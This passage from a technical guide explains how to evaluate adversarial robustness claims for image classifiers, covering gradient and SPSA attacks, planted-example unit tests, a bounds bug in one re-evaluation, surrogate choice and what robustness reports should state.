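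Running more attack steps helped against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on CIFAR-100, well below the AutoAttack figures. Zhang and colleagues think the many steps helped PGD cope with the defence's randomness.

The study's attacks used exact gradients, so it gives no figure for the effect of changing the probe size. Someone testing the same defence with SPSA would have to try several sizes, because the defence adds noise to every picture.

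### Plotting a slice of the loss

To examine a slice of the loss surface around an image, the evaluator picks two perpendicular directions, one towards an adversarial example and one random, and computes the loss on a grid of points in the plane they span. If the attack has found no adversarial example, the evaluator can use one found with a larger perturbation bound or on a simplified copy of the model.

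Zhang and colleagues plotted the same slice of the loss surface in three ways. With the defence running normally, the surface had so many tall spikes that simple gradient descent was unlikely to cross it. When they used the same random choices for every point, the surface became much smoother but kept a marked local minimum where an attack could get stuck. When they averaged the loss over several random draws, the overall shape was stable and only small spikes remained. The randomness therefore caused most of the spikes, but it was not the only obstacle.

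A plateau in the slice would suggest a vote, rounding or saturated probabilities. A smooth slice is weak evidence that the attack works, since it covers only two of the 3,072 input dimensions.

### Planting adversarial examples

The most direct check is to run the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a check as a unit test, the programmer's term for a small test of one component. For each picture x, the test works as follows.

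1. Draw random pictures well inside the allowed bound and put them in one class together with x. Draw one or more pictures on the edge of the bound and put them in a second class.
2. Run all of these pictures through the network and record the output of the layer before the last.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two classes perfectly, and rescale it so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. If perfect separation is impossible, skip this picture.
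4. Attack the new two-class model from x, using exactly the attack under test. The pictures on the edge are adversarial examples by construction, so a good attack should find one of them or another like them.
5. Try random pictures within the bound as well, about as many as the attack evaluated.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The evaluator should start with the hardest version of the test, which places the new boundary very close to the planted pictures, and make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if no version gives it a high score, or if random trials do nearly as well, which shows that the test was too easy.

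The planted-weakness test works with any attack, including SPSA and RayS. The attack from the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere missed the planted weakness on 40% of pictures, so its failure to break the real defence was poor evidence of robustness.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published evaluations that had overstated robustness, and 11 failed. In one case the attack scored 0.04, and the code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

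Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used an attack that worked correctly but started from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random trials succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal anything. Passing is necessary for a sound evaluation, but it isn't sufficient. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed, with scores below 0.95.

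Redundant defences need a modified test. For Verma and Swami's error-correcting code, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a set of two-class outputs instead of one. The same approach should work for a majority vote if each member gets its own new last layer and the vote stays in place, so the attack still has to fool most members at once.

If the defence can reject pictures, the planted pictures must be ones that it accepts. A second, inverted test then asks the attack to find pictures that the defence rejects. An attack that ignores the rejection rule will usually fail this test. One published attack scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the rejection rule scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

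### Removing the randomness and the aggregation rule

Fixing the random choices makes the loss easier to study, but an adversarial example found that way may work only for those choices. Averaging the gradient over many draws avoids this. In a test on 32 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging made a large difference, but that using more than 100 draws per step did not consistently improve the results.

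If the defence picks one of several networks at random, the attack also has to account for all of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) illustrates this with three ImageNet pictures and a bound of 4/255. AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD fooled neither network in the ensemble, while an attack designed for such ensembles fooled both.

Replacing the aggregation rule helped most on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues swapped CrossMax for a plain mean of the layers' logits, they could reliably lower the model's accuracy. CrossMax might have been making the model more robust or merely obscuring the gradient, so they tested the images that fooled the averaging copy on the full defence. Many of them fooled it too, so the full defence had adversarial examples that its own gradient did not lead to.

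Each row below adds one change to the row above, apart from the last, which counts a picture as broken if either of two attacks succeeds:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Change | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | | 64.1% | |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | −27.1 | 47.9% | −16.2 |
| PGD with 500 steps instead | 54.0% | −7.8 | 34.6% | −13.3 |
| Transfer from the averaging copy | 32.6% | −21.4 | 22.2% | −12.4 |
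| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | −5.1 | 19.5% | −2.7 |
| More draws, adjusted steps and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | −16.2 | 13.8% | −5.7 |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% | −0.4 | 13.6% | −0.2 |

The contribution of each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. Averaging over draws looks unimportant partly because the 500 PGD steps had already averaged out some of the randomness, and partly because the number of draws only rises to as many as 100 per step in the next row.

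The second attack adjusts its own step size and starts with a larger bound so that it can find a promising direction before the final bound restricts it. It uses three times the final bound for the first 30% of its steps, twice the final bound for the next 30%, and the final bound for the rest. With 1,000 steps, it reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two attacks are built differently, but their results were within a few points of each other, which suggests that neither had a serious fault.

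The figures come from 100 images from each dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran every test ten times and report a spread of 2.4 points for the final CIFAR-10 result, but that spread reflects only randomness between runs. The choice of images alone means the 11% could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 19%, which is still far below 61.8%.

### The bug in the first version

The first version of the re-evaluation had reported accuracy near zero, and that result was wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains the error. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept the picture within 8/255 of the round's starting point. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the bound from there, so the changes added up:

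| Round | Largest change from the original picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | Up to 160/255 |

Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the problem when his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, did not reproduce the results. The re-evaluation team confirmed the error in December 2024. One line of code that prints the largest pixel difference between the original and altered images would have caught it.

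For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and wrote a separate script that only loads them and tests them against the original defence. Such a script should measure each image's distance from the stored original, check that every colour value is valid, and use the true label. It must also run the complete defence, not the simplified copy, with fresh random draws. These checks matter as much for SPSA and RayS, because a false success makes a model look less robust than it is.

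Fort accepts that properly bounded attacks weaken the defence but disputes how much. He measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that uses all 54 layers of the network. He also argues that some successful attacks change what a person sees. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two pictures and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues also found that some, but not all, of their perturbations looked like the new class.

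They reject a related argument for the defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had produced recognisable images of a chosen class by starting from a plain grey picture and following the model's gradient towards that class. Many robust models behave this way, so the images seemed to be a sign of robustness. But an earlier defence called ME-Net had also produced interpretable changes, and it kept little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Recognisable images show that the gradient carries information about the classes over large distances, but not that the model resists small changes.

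### "SPSA is weaker than PGD, so there is no masking"

Many evaluators run SPSA alongside PGD and conclude that the gradients are sound if SPSA does worse. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) draws this conclusion for most of its models. A kernel machine classifies an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. The study compares several kinds of kernel machine with neural networks, mainly on greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so D = 784.

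Their SPSA attack used 16 random directions per estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. With 16 directions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{16+783}} \approx 0.14$$

and with 32 it is 0.20. If all gradient entries have the same size, 16 directions get about 56% of the signs right, and one sign step gains about 11% of what an exact step would. Errors partly cancel over many steps, so the attack isn't useless, but it should lose to PGD on almost any model with a usable gradient.

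SPSA also loses to PGD on a model whose gradient is only partly usable. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, tested on Fashion-MNIST with a bound of 8/255, had 50.7% accuracy under PGD and 77.3% under SPSA. If masking had raised the PGD figure by 20 points, to 70.7%, that figure would still have been below the SPSA one, and the comparison would again have suggested no masking. For the models in the study's tables, the gap at this bound on Fashion-MNIST ranged from 4.9 to 26.6 points, and masking that raised accuracy under PGD by less than the gap would not reverse the order.

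Using more directions would make the comparison stricter but would not solve the problem that Yadav and colleagues used cross-entropy loss for every attack. Where that loss is flat, both attacks fail, as they do against a majority vote. Croce and Hein's tests had already shown how much an attack can miss when it uses only cross-entropy loss.

This matters most for the study's more surprising results. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy at a bound of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The study's table comparing SPSA with PGD for this model covers two other datasets. The 73.4% may be real, but it should be checked with a margin-based loss and a planted-example test before anyone relies on it.

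Comparing SPSA with PGD is more useful picture by picture. If SPSA breaks a picture that PGD does not, PGD has definitely failed on that picture, even if SPSA does worse overall. Comparing their final margins, as Uesato and colleagues did, also helps if SPSA uses enough directions. On a 784-pixel picture, the evaluator can estimate the gradient much better than 16 directions allow, since measuring every coordinate separately takes only 1,568 queries. But very short probes would only reproduce the gradient that PGD already uses, so the evaluator should also try longer ones.

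The opposite order is a clear warning, because SPSA has less information than PGD and should not win. Yadav and colleagues found this with random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with a large number of random waves. For the Laplacian kernel on KMNIST, the accuracy was:

| Bound | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 4/255 | 85.8% | 56.3% |
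| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

At 8/255, PGD overstated the model's robustness by at least 54 points. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the very high frequencies of some of the random waves. SPSA probably did better because its probes were long enough to skip over the finest ripples. A badly chosen loss or step size could also make PGD do worse than SPSA. The 30.1% is only an upper bound on the model's robustness, and it comes from an attack with poor gradient estimates.

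### When the model really is robust

Sometimes an attack finds few adversarial examples because few exist. Adversarial training is the clearest case, since its results have held up under years of stronger attacks while those of most other unproven defences have not.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks with a bound of 4/255. Two of the attacks, BASES and TREMBA, combine queries with surrogates, another name for substitute networks. On an undefended ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of pictures and TREMBA on 89.6%. On robust networks, the success rates were much lower:

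| Attack | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| BASES | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip, labels only | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack, full access | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Much of this failure reflects real robustness. On the ResNet-50, even AutoAttack failed on 56% of pictures, but it succeeded nearly three times as often as Square Attack, the best of the black-box attacks. If both were run on the same pictures, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about a third of those that survived Square Attack. An evaluator who ran only SignFlip would have reported that about 96% of pictures survived.

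More queries would not have revealed this. In a separate test, apparently with a larger bound, doubling the queries raised BASES's success on the robust ResNet-50 only from 13.8% to 14.1%, and TREMBA's from 32.7% to 37.8%. The owner of an adversarially trained model should therefore take the robustness figure from the strongest gradient attack and use SPSA or RayS only to look for images that the gradient attack missed.

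### Choosing a surrogate

Changing the surrogate helped more than adding queries. When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacks robust surrogates, success against robust targets rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. BASES's success against the Swin-L network rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. But against an undefended target, robust surrogates lowered success by about 35 points. Robust networks had gradients more like each other's than like those of ordinary networks, even across very different designs.

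Models with better AutoAttack results generally also resist black-box attacks, but one ensemble was an exception. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one and ranked second on the leaderboard, yet several surrogate attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary member made it vulnerable to attacks built on ordinary surrogates.

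In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that use several surrogates, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They conclude that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they ignored the choice of surrogates and left out robust targets. In their tests, attacks refined by querying the target did little or no better than attacks built without querying it. A surrogate attack may therefore fail only because the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

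For a transfer attack, the owner of a model can do better than any outside network by using a copy of the defence with the vote or CrossMax replaced by a mean. The copy shares all of the target's weights, which is probably why transfer worked so well for Zhang and colleagues.

### Letting the loss decide

When a gradient is only sometimes right, an attack can use it to suggest changes and check whether each one helps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) applies this idea to attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The attack picks pixels at random, weighted by the gradient, uses the gradient's sign to set their new values, and keeps the change only if the true loss improves.

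Checking each change before accepting it mattered more than any other part of the design. When the attack accepted every change, it failed on between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more pictures. The gradient was especially misleading on one CIFAR-10 network trained against a gradient attack of this kind. The best version of that gradient attack left the network with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for a random search that ignores gradients and 58.0% for the new attack.

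The method needs gradients, and the paper does not test it under L-infinity or L2 bounds. It also needs a loss that changes as the attack gets closer to succeeding, so an evaluator who adapts the method to a majority vote should use the members' average margin to decide which changes to accept, and use the vote only to check the final image.

### What a report must state

A robustness figure is useful to others only if they can tell what the attack tried. A report should include:

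- **The test conditions.** Give the norm, the bound, the pixel scale and the attacker's level of access. Say whether the percentage covers all test pictures or only those that the model classified correctly before the attack, and how the report counts rejected pictures.
- **The attack's settings.** Give the loss, step size and number of steps, and for SPSA the probe size and number of directions. Choose the settings on pictures that are not part of the final test.
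- **The cost.** Give the number of queries per picture, with failures included, and the accuracy at several budgets. For gradient attacks, count backward passes too.
- **Evidence that the attack works.** Give its success rate on an undefended copy, its unit-test score and the success rate of random trials on the same test.
- **The randomness.** Say how many draws the attack averaged, how many times the evaluator repeated the test, and how many wrong answers count as a success when the same picture can get different labels.
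- **The adaptation.** Describe which parts of the defence the attack removed or replaced, and confirm that the final pictures fooled the complete defence.
- **The independent check.** Give the largest change in any saved picture, measured from the original, and publish the pictures if possible.
- **The uncertainty.** Give the number of pictures and the sampling error, and write "at most" before the robust accuracy.

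A report that compares two attacks should also count the pictures that only one of them broke, because accuracy figures alone don't show this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 pictures that the standard set of three attacks missed, and the standard set broke 263 that the new attack missed.
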